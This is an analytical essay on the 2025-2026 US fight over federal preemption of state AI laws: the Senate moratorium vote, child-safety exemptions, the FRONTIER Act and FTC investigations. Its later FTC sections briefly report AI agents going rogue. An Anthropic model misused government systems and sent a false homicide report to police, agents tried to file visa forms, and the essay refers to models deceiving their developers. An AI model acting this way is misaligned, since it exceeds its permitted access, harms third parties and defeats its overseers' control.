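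Opposition built within a day. On June 30 Common Sense Media (2025) complained that the senators had written the new language without its input, and accused them of trying to roll back states' progress on protecting children from social media and AI. A coalition of more than 130 organisations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, said the changes endangered the child-safety laws they were supposed to spare. The right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis attacked the same loophole, and mentioned children and content creators together.

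Blackburn withdrew her support that Monday. News From The States reported that she called the language unacceptable and wanted states to keep their powers until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act, her own social media bill. Critics outside the Senate had found the flaw in the wording, and children's groups were prominent among them. This is the strongest evidence that child safety affected the outcome.

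### The count

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and Democrats and two allied independents held the other 47. Striking the clause took a simple majority, so even if all 47 voted to strike it, they needed four Republicans to join them. With only three, the vote would have tied and the amendment would have failed. Earlier in the same session, an amendment to strike a school-voucher programme had failed with exactly 50 votes.

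Reports from the time named six Republican senators who opposed the moratorium or were expected to. On June 27, the Texas Tribune (2025) listed Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among its most ardent opponents. News From The States reported that Jerry Moran of Kansas was also expected to vote against it, and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) names Susan Collins of Maine as a sponsor of the amendment that struck it.

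| Stage | Republicans against the clause | Votes to strike, with 47 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, before the compromise | Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson, Paul | 51 |
| June 29, after Blackburn's deal | Hawley, Johnson, Paul | 50 (fails) |
| June 30, if Moran joined and Blackburn had stayed with Cruz | Hawley, Johnson, Moran, Paul | 51 |
| July 1, with Blackburn back and Collins a sponsor | Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Johnson, Moran, Paul | 53 |

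The table is based on the untested assumption that everyone who disliked the ten-year ban would also have voted against the five-year one. If they had, the clause could have fallen by one vote even without Blackburn's opposition. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily". He had reason to exaggerate, but John Thune, the majority leader, had also predicted that some version would stay in the bill, according to PYMNTS. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, said afterwards in a statement carried by PBS News that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. The vote would probably have been close, with Blackburn's consent making it easier for Republicans with milder doubts to support the clause.

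The Congressional Record suggests how a close vote became 99–1. Early on July 1, Cruz told the Senate that the other side had backed out a couple of hours before. He said that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, withdrew the compromise, and proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment to strike by voice vote, which would not record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. By then a vote to keep the clause could achieve nothing, and it would have put a senator on record supporting a measure that its own sponsor had given up. Fifty-two Republicans, including Cruz, voted to strike it, and 46 of them do not appear in the table. A few of those 46 may have had doubts all along, but their votes are not evidence of what defeated the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, cast the only vote to keep it.

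Blackburn and her allies could also threaten to vote against the whole bill, which was a stronger threat than an amendment. Inside Privacy reports that the bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50 on Vice President Vance's vote. Three Republicans must therefore have opposed it, and a fourth who cared enough about state AI laws could have bargained by threatening to defeat it. Daily Caller News Foundation reports that dropping the clause removed a major sticking point for some conservatives who were uneasy about the bill. The ban also put the bill at risk in the House, where Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had said that she would vote against the bill if it returned with the ban in it. The House margin was one vote, so losing her could have been enough to defeat it.

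### Child safety against the other explanations

Blackburn is the only one of the first four Republicans whose reasons clearly included children. Her state is also the home of country music, and the ELVIS Act gave her a separate reason to leave the deal, since Arnold and Bullock thought the amendment exposed it. On the floor she gave another reason, regretting that the compromise had failed to protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members who had raised concerns. She credited the states with "protecting children in the virtual space" and protecting entertainers only later, when she presented her own amendment.

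Hawley signed Blackburn's letter to Thune against the clause. He chaired the hearing where Garcia testified, but not until September, so it can't explain his position in June. Paul and Johnson are small-government conservatives, so states' rights is the more natural motive for them. Rick Scott of Florida, who hadn't declared a position, said in June that he "likes states' rights", according to a news report reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025).

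The states' rights argument also had organised support. Inside Privacy lists letters against the ban from legislators in all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Republican senators can ignore a children's charity more easily than they can ignore a governor of their own party. Many of the officials were also worried about children, so the letters overlap with the child-safety campaign. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes a complaint by the National Conference of State Legislatures that raises federalism, children's safety and infrastructure money in one sentence.

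Cruz's solution to the Byrd Rule, which tied the ban to broadband grants, gave opponents a new argument. Axios (2025) reports that it backfired. Advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose the full $42 billion, not just their share of the $500 million, and this frightened people who had no opinion about AI. The bill's text gives the warning some support. If a state took any of the new money and then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could cancel "grant funds awarded" to it, and the clause does not limit that to the new funds.

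AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025) favours another explanation, conservative distrust of technology companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, called this distrust "the differentiating factor". Much of it came from anger about social media companies suppressing speech during the pandemic, an issue unrelated to child safety. Davis went on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators, and said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

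Fatigue explains the size of the margin better than it explains the defeat. The session ran for 27 hours, and the AI vote came after 4 a.m. At about 3:30 a.m., The Washington Times (2025) reports, Thune was still working on changes to food-stamp cuts to win over Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. Leaders who were still seeking votes for the bill had good reason to drop a clause that was losing them support.

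Statements made before the vote are better evidence of motive, because after a 99–1 result everyone could claim credit. Blackburn's mention of children came before the vote, as did the opposition of Common Sense Media and the coalition. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in a statement carried by The Seattle Medium that Congress "will not sell out our kids", but he said this after the vote, so it is weaker evidence. Cantwell had attacked the compromise for doing nothing for children, but the examples in her victory statement were robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles.

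Cantwell's earlier attack is also the best guide to what "child safety" meant that June. It listed lawsuits against Meta, TikTok and Snapchat but not Garcia's, although she had won her ruling only weeks before, and it mentioned chatbots mainly as the subject of proposed state laws. The Raine family had not yet sued OpenAI. So the vote is evidence that children's groups can help defeat a preemption bill, but parents who blamed chatbots for a death had at most a small part in it.

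The moratorium might well have failed even without the children's groups, because the musicians, the governors and the broadband money would still have worked against it. The children's groups probably contributed by making the compromise hard for Blackburn to defend at home. That mattered most in the last two days, when her support was the moratorium's best chance of surviving.

### What the vote left the states free to do

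Blackburn's exemption would not have protected state laws on frontier AI. The amendment barred any "design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability" or similar requirement on AI models unless a generally applicable law imposed it. A law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents is a documentation requirement that applies only to AI models. Child-safety laws were at least on the list of exceptions, so states could have argued in court that they were exempt. The defeat therefore helped frontier laws more than child-safety laws, compared with how each would have fared under the compromise. California and New York went on to pass laws on frontier developers, and many states passed chatbot laws.

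Those frontier laws might have survived the moratorium. Under the compromise, a state could keep its laws by refusing the money. After a $25 million set-aside, the fund came to $475 million, or an average of $9.5 million per state. California and New York could easily have turned that down, and a frontier law in either state reaches most of the companies that matter. Cantwell replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money. If she was right, the states had a good constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that Congress could not threaten to withdraw states' existing Medicaid funding to make them accept an expansion of the programme.

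The House version was stricter but also open to constitutional challenge. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, holding that Congress may regulate private conduct but may not give orders to state legislatures. The House version would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws without setting federal rules for AI companies in their place. The companies would have answered that it gave them a federal right to operate free of state regulation, which Congress can grant.

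Even so, a successful challenge would probably have taken years. State legislators have little reason to spend a session on a frontier bill that courts may suspend, especially when opponents can point to a federal ban. A five-year pause that began in July 2025 would have lasted until mid-2030, and the Hugging Face breach came one year into that period. The vote probably mattered most for what legislators were willing to attempt, an effect that is easy to underrate because it is hard to measure.

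The children's groups rejected the compromise because they thought its protection for children was worthless, and nobody offered them a version that worked. They were not trying to save frontier laws. Marsha Blackburn did not oppose preemption in principle. Her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) describes the Kids Online Safety Act as "federally preemptive legislation", and by March 2026 she was proposing a single federal rulebook for AI with protections for children and creators. With a cleaner exemption, Cruz might have kept her vote.

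## How exemptions for child protection changed the fight over federal preemption

Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support for the 2025 moratorium because its exemption for laws protecting children seemed ineffective. This gave those who still wanted to override state AI laws an obvious reason to write a stronger exemption. By July 2026, the leading House bill would have left state laws protecting minors in force while overriding state laws on catastrophic risk.

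An exemption for child-protection laws can split the opposition to preemption without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 60 members of a 100-seat chamber oppose a bill overriding every state AI law, and that 15 of them object only because it would void laws protecting children. If the sponsors exempt those laws, 45 opponents remain and the bill passes. The sponsors give up little if they mainly wanted to override other laws. The bill still overrides state laws on frontier developers, which the 15 members had been helping to protect even though they may never have had an opinion about them.

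For this to work, people who care only about children's laws have to trust the exemption, which they didn't in 2025, and there have to be enough of them to change the result. The 99–1 vote gives some reason to doubt that there are, since Blackburn was the only early Republican opponent who clearly acted for children.

### What the executive branch exempted

Republican leaders first tried again without relying on an exemption. On November 18, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they might add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Trump urged them the same day to put it there "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The plan would have nullified laws in both Republican and Democratic states, so parents' groups fought it for the same reason as in July, and negotiators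 left it out of the bill.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11. The order directs two of his advisers to draft legislation overriding state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The draft "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" child safety, data-center infrastructure, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. The list doesn't include frontier safety, though the advisers may add other topics.

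The exemption limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress. The same order also creates a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and makes states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. Neither provision exempts child safety, so the advocacy group PACT had grounds for attacking the order on parents' behalf in *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*.

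Frontier laws fared worse under the order. The Commerce Department is to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information", and the Federal Communications Commission is to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. State frontier laws consist largely of disclosure and reporting requirements. Not everyone on Trump's side opposed such requirements, however. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework* lists transparency with child safety among the protections that a federal framework should distinguish from "ideological mandates".

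The administration's main early target was Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which concerned neither child safety nor frontier AI. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the law, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. In February, despite the promise to spare child safety, the White House had also helped to stop Utah's HB 286, which combined a child protection plan with frontier rules.

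The advisers' recommendations came out on March 20, 2026. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the central request, that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that it extends to state laws regulating AI development. An unsigned online summary, *Trump Admin Releases National AI Framework on March 20, 2026* (2026), lists child safety, fraud prevention, zoning and government procurement as the areas left to the states. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes further recommendations for children, covering age verification, privacy protections and tools for parents. The advisers seem to have understood that an exemption alone might not win over the children's groups.

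Blackburn had released her own framework two days earlier. It would override some state AI rules, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that it would explicitly let states pass laws with greater protections. This is close to floor preemption, which Trahan adopted eight months later. So although Blackburn had come to support a single national rulebook, her version left more room for state frontier laws than the White House's did.

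The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement of July 1 relies instead on implied preemption, the doctrine under which federal law overrides a conflicting state law even if Congress never expressly said so. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC's theory is that consumers expect accurate answers from AI, so a company that makes its model less accurate to satisfy a state law may be deceiving them. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's law as its example, calling such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the FTC does not object in the statement to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

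On this theory, children's laws are more vulnerable to preemption than frontier laws, because many chatbot laws change what a model tells its users, while a requirement to publish a safety plan does not. If a state made chatbots refuse to tell a 15-year-old how much of a medicine is dangerous, a company could argue that the state was suppressing a truthful answer. The risk is probably small, because a policy statement is only guidance and a judge would have to accept the theory. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to override state law.

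### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress drafted more careful proposals. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would not have affected state laws on the use or deployment of AI, or general laws that do not single out AI.

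Most chatbot laws would have survived as rules on deployment, so the draft didn't need to name them. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that the draft, at roughly 260 pages, did not mention protecting children. Obernolte's spokesperson said he wanted those protections in separate legislation. This is the clearest evidence that a sponsor split the two agendas on purpose, although he could just as well have done so to keep the bill manageable as to divide the opposition.

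The draft would have overridden the state frontier laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's office described these as "federalized", meaning that similar duties would move into federal law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) confirms that the federal duties closely track the state ones. The draft also added audits by licensed outside bodies every six months. But the forum warns that many state laws do not separate development from deployment. A chatbot law about how companies offer the product would be fairly safe from preemption. If it required changes to how a model is trained, tested or designed before release, a company could argue that it regulates development.

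The sponsors later split the draft into smaller bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. Its exemption for children is explicit.

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to adopt or enforce any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or the reporting of safety incidents to government. Section 9(c) preserves several kinds of state law, including those on "the protection of minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems". It gives sexual content, self-harm, exploitation, age verification and parental controls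 as examples.

The exemption for minors is unusually broad. The neighbouring clause, on consumer protection and other rules for the use of AI, applies only if a state puts no duties on developers over training, testing or release, but the clause on minors has no such condition. A state could therefore require a developer to test a model before release for what it tells a suicidal teenager, and to publish the results, but could not require the same for help with nerve agents. Under section 9, a law like HB 286 could still require a child protection plan but not a frontier safety plan.

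Much of the exemption is legally unnecessary. Section 9(b) would not preempt a law on parental controls anyway, because such a law has nothing to do with catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The exemption matters mainly for incident reporting, because the bill's list of covered events includes a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which could describe a chatbot whose suicide safeguards fail. Otherwise, the exemption mostly reassures advocates who disliked the 2025 wording.

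Section 9 has several problems from the point of view of frontier oversight:

- The word "new" is ambiguous. It might spare laws already on the books, or it might mean any duty beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently intended the second reading, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three existing state laws as the clause's targets.
- The ban covers more companies than the federal duties do. Those duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds an AI model. Suppose a company trains a model with half that computing power and it turns out to be very good at attacking power grids. The company would owe no federal safety plan, and no state could demand one. Officials could raise the federal threshold by regulation but could not lower it.
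- The ban has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety framework and commission their first audit. The states' equivalents could lapse in the meantime.
- The ban has no expiry date either, whereas the June draft's would have ended after three years.

However, section 9(b) as written leaves states free to make developers liable for a catastrophe. Lawsuits like Megan Garcia's would continue, and state laws creating new grounds for suing might also survive. Strangely, the bill bars the mildest kind of state frontier law, a duty to publish and report, but allows liability, which is more burdensome. This is probably because the sponsors set out to replace three particular statutes.

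Section 8 would also give the Commerce Secretary a power that no state has, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue to enforce the bill's transparency and audit duties, though states could no longer write such rules themselves.

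One clause in section 8 makes an order from the Secretary the only way for any federal officer, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

### The Senate's version

By September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that the bill's duty of care would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and that companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was not publicly settled how far the bill would override state laws or whether it would include an exemption for child protection.

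A federal duty of care would be a substantial gain for frontier oversight and would require more of companies than the disclosure rules in California, New York and Illinois. The power to block a release also looks broader than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, since it would not obviously depend on an imminent risk. But how much power the government would have and who would run the tests were still in dispute.

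Child safety was again handled separately from the frontier bill. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on that bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation. He chairs the committee that would handle both, so he could offer children's groups a federal child-safety law as well as an exemption for state laws.

### Whether the opposition actually split

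The strategy had not yet led Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026. That alone doesn't show that the coalition held together, because a divided coalition can still defeat a bill that is weak for other reasons.

Twelve days after the June draft appeared, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against its three-year freeze. According to Broadband Breakfast, they warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The draft exempted laws on deployment, but the signers did not trust the boundary between exempt and frozen laws. Their worry matches the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis and resembles the one that defeated Blackburn's compromise. The letter is only modest evidence of unity, because state legislators have an interest in keeping the power to legislate on any subject and the exemption was unlikely to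 win them over.

Frontier-safety groups kept using child safety as an argument. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that states had laws that "do far more for Americans on issues like child safety" than the draft did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the draft would have left most of those child-safety laws in force. It is easy to see why he made it, since a frontier-safety group that objected only to losing SB 53 would have had far fewer listeners.

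The behaviour of children's organisations would be a better test, and the evidence weakly suggests a split. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the labour federation AFL-CIO among the draft's critics, but no children's group. Parents had been prominent opponents of the defense-bill plan seven months earlier. However, Hendrix's list is a sample, and some children's groups may have objected elsewhere. In Congress, the Democrats who rejected the draft included Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, so the draft's frontier provisions did not satisfy everyone who cared about frontier risk.

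The exemption may have mattered more for recruiting sponsors. The push to put preemption in the defense bill came from Republicans, while three of the six House members who introduced the FRONTIER Act were Democrats. A Democrat can sponsor preemption more easily if nobody can accuse her of voiding laws that protect children. But those Democrats also got audits, incident reports and emergency powers, which probably did more to win their support.

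Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, would leave children's safety to the states and catastrophic risk to Washington. But he also signed the June letter, and Keith reports that he plans to bring HB 286 back in 2027, although section 9(b) would bar its core. These positions are consistent if he thinks that states should stand aside only once Congress has acted. He told the same panel that he was not confident of a comprehensive federal law within a year, and said of a three-year ban that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

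Trahan's proposal of November 19 is the strongest evidence that frontier laws were not abandoned. It would set a federal floor, sparing stronger state laws on pathogens as well as those on children. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

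The Democrats' election victory is a more likely cause of this change than the children's groups. The frontier-focused group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, but she still introduced a bill with a federal ceiling in July. She moved to a floor sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, when she no longer needed as many Republican votes in the House. If Republicans had kept the House, the bill with the narrower exemption might well have advanced instead, which would have tested who would defend SB 53.

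### The case for dividing the work

Some people would defend the split even if it had no political advantages. A model trained in California can help someone in Ohio attack a hospital in Texas, so the harm doesn't fall mainly on the state that writes the rules. A state legislature has little reason to spend money protecting people in other states. Judging whether a model could help make a pathogen takes specialists and classified information that the federal government has and most states lack. Only the federal government could order a model offline nationwide.

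Children's safety is a better fit for the states because it overlaps with schools, family law and consumer protection, which states already handle, and because parents in different states disagree about how much supervision a teenager needs. Dean Ball's model statute follows roughly the same principle, with uniform national rules for developers and state authority over uses and deployments. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defends the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork".

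These are good reasons for a federal frontier law, but weaker reasons for voiding the state ones. If states tend to neglect harms outside their borders, the danger is that they will do too little, and banning state action doesn't fix that. There is also a real danger that one large state could burden the whole country by regulating a model too strictly. That would be a strong objection to a state licensing scheme or a state power to block releases, but it's hard to see how it applies to a law requiring a company to publish a safety plan, which costs a frontier developer very little.

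The patchwork argument also fits children's laws better than frontier laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, told the December panel that some state online-safety laws require companies to verify ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. Those are mostly laws for protecting minors, which the FRONTIER Act would preserve. The three frontier laws, however, closely resemble each other, and a company could satisfy their different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest.

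So the bill would remove the smaller conflict and leave the larger one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Since most of the 131 state AI laws it counted for 2025 had nothing to do with frontier models, replacing three statutes would presumably deliver only a small part of the saving. The exemption is based on what voters would defend, which is politically understandable but doesn't match the economic argument for preemption.

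Floor preemption keeps the national standard without the ban, but someone has to decide which law is more protective. The New York and Illinois laws require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft. But the draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm, while the state definitions included cases of models deceiving their developers. A company could argue that a state law stricter on deadlines was weaker on scope and therefore void. Courts could compare the laws provision by provision, which would let a state keep its 72-hour rule regardless of the rest of its statute. Alan Butler of EPIC proposed a simpler approach to the same panel, in which Congress matches the strongest state protections and ordinary conflict rules settle any direct contradiction.

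## The Federal Trade Commission: from companion chatbots to frontier developers

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier developers, but the FTC did not need one to start investigating them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. Thirteen months later it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents. The FTC already had the authority for the second investigation, and had used it on OpenAI, before it asked any company about companion chatbots. So although the sequence resembles what the vehicle theory predicts, the FTC was not extending to rogue agents powers it had first used on behalf of children.

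### From questions to penalties

The FTC enforces consumer-protection law under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Its mildest tool is a study under Section 6(b), which compels companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* describes one from October 2026, in which companies had 45 days to answer and could petition to narrow or cancel the FTC's orders. The answers usually go into a public report on the industry.

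A civil investigative demand is closer to a subpoena. It requires a company to hand over documents or give testimony, and the FTC uses it to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. The commissioners must first pass a resolution that defines the subject of the investigation. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The commissioners can then vote to issue a complaint if they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that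 benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, which usually lasts 20 years and doesn't require them to admit wrongdoing. In data-security cases, the order typically requires the company to run a written security programme, pay an outside assessor to check it every two years, and report breaches to the FTC. A similar order about dangerous models would resemble the frontier bills, with their safety plans, audits and incident reports, but it would bind only the company that signed it.

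FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes, but the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek penalties from a company that breaks an existing order, knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, or knowingly does something that the Commission has already held unlawful in a litigated case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed the agency's quickest way to recover customers' money.

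These conditions favour children's cases. The FTC's rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers the personal data of children under 13, so the agency can seek penalties for a first offence. It has no equivalent rule on the safety of AI models. A developer that carelessly let an agent attack other companies would probably receive an order first and face penalties only for what it did afterwards.

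The penalties may also be small. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counted separately. At that rate, a company that ignored an order for a year would owe about $19 million, less than the Kill Switch Act would allow for a single day. Penalties become large when the FTC can count many separate violations, for example one for each customer. Facebook paid $5 billion in a 2019 settlement, but only after a second alleged offence, the breach of a 2012 privacy order.

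### The 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC chose a 6(b) study for companion chatbots. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a market study of how they affect children's mental health, so the idea had support inside the agency as well as from the families. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders, which PPC Land dates to September 10, 2025. The orders went to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic.

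The FTC (2025) asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, produce the chatbots' answers, and design and approve characters. It also asked how they test for harm before and after release, what they do to reduce it, what they tell users and parents about the risks, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

The questions about testing are closest to those a frontier regulator would ask. But the inquiry concerned harm to children and teenagers, so a company could have answered them all without mentioning cyberattacks or pathogens.

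The companies had 45 days from receiving the orders to respond, so their answers were due in late October 2025 or soon after. Lennett reported at the time that the FTC had set no date for finishing the inquiry. The FTC published a staff report from its 6(b) study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers a year after sending the orders in January 2024, but its 6(b) study of social media and video streaming took nearly four years. At the slower pace, a chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

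The answers might also lead to a case instead of a report. A 6(b) study has no specific law-enforcement purpose, but Commissioner Mark Meador said in a statement reproduced by techyes that the Commission should act if later, targeted inquiries showed that companies had broken the law. Press coverage of the 2026 investigation mentions no such case and no findings from the study. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) gives the partnerships study as the precedent and doesn't mention the chatbot study.

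### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, after a report in the New York Post, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) calls the investigation the first official American regulatory action on rogue AI agents. A senior official told Reuters that the agency would demand information and compel testimony from executives at the leading developers and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. ABC News reported that the legal basis is Section 5 and that the FTC was looking at possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

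Sources disagree about whether the investigation began before the Hugging Face breach, and so about how far the child-safety campaigns could have prompted it.

- An early report, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*, cites a source who said that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson launched the investigation before the attack. In Reuters' later version, the senior official claimed only that Ferguson "had concerns" about the companies before the attack, which then made the matter more urgent.
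- Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the investigation had been under way "for weeks" and that it predated OpenAI's disclosure of the breach, which was ten weeks earlier.
- CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) puts the start in the summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, have it "earlier this year".
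- According to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), the New York Post reported that it had been running for months.

A start in late June or early July would fit nearly all of these accounts. But that timing would not show that concern about children was the cause, because none of these reports explains what Ferguson's concerns were. They could have been about chatbots, marketing or privacy.

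On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Demands to outside AI organisations were to follow.

On October 26, the day Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the agency demanded testimony from its executives. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand appears to confirm the warning about scrutiny. But an FTC spokesperson told her that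 people at other AI companies had also received demands, so the evidence that the agency singled out Anthropic is thin. As of November 4, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the Force told all AI companies to report security incidents immediately and fix them. Infobae reports that in one incident an Anthropic model sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police, and in another, agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website.

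Prompt reporting of incidents is one of the main goals of frontier-oversight advocates, so this instruction may matter more to them than the FTC's demands for documents. The instruction came from the White House in response to autonomous agents, and it's unclear what law would let the Force punish a company that didn't report an incident.

### Whether the chatbot inquiry helped

If the 2025 chatbot inquiry built capacity for the 2026 investigation, the two should share staff, legal authority, questions or findings. The FTC named Alysa Bernstein and Erik Jones of its Bureau of Consumer Protection as the lead staff on the chatbot inquiry. Reports on the 2026 investigation don't name its staff. The same bureau is probably involved, since it handles consumer protection for the whole agency, but that would be true even if the chatbot inquiry had never happened.

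The FTC's legal authority to investigate AI companies predates its chatbot study. In November 2023 it passed a ten-year resolution authorising civil investigative demands in cases about AI products and services, whereas the resolution behind the chatbot study covers companies that offer AI companions. In July 2023, more than a year before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about its data security and about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people.

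Both inquiries cover testing or safeguards, what companies tell the public, and how they handle personal data. This overlap follows from Section 5, because the FTC needs a company's marketing to prove deception and its safeguards to judge unfairness. It would have asked for both in any consumer-protection investigation of a technology company. The 2026 demands add security incidents, as one would expect if agents were the main concern.

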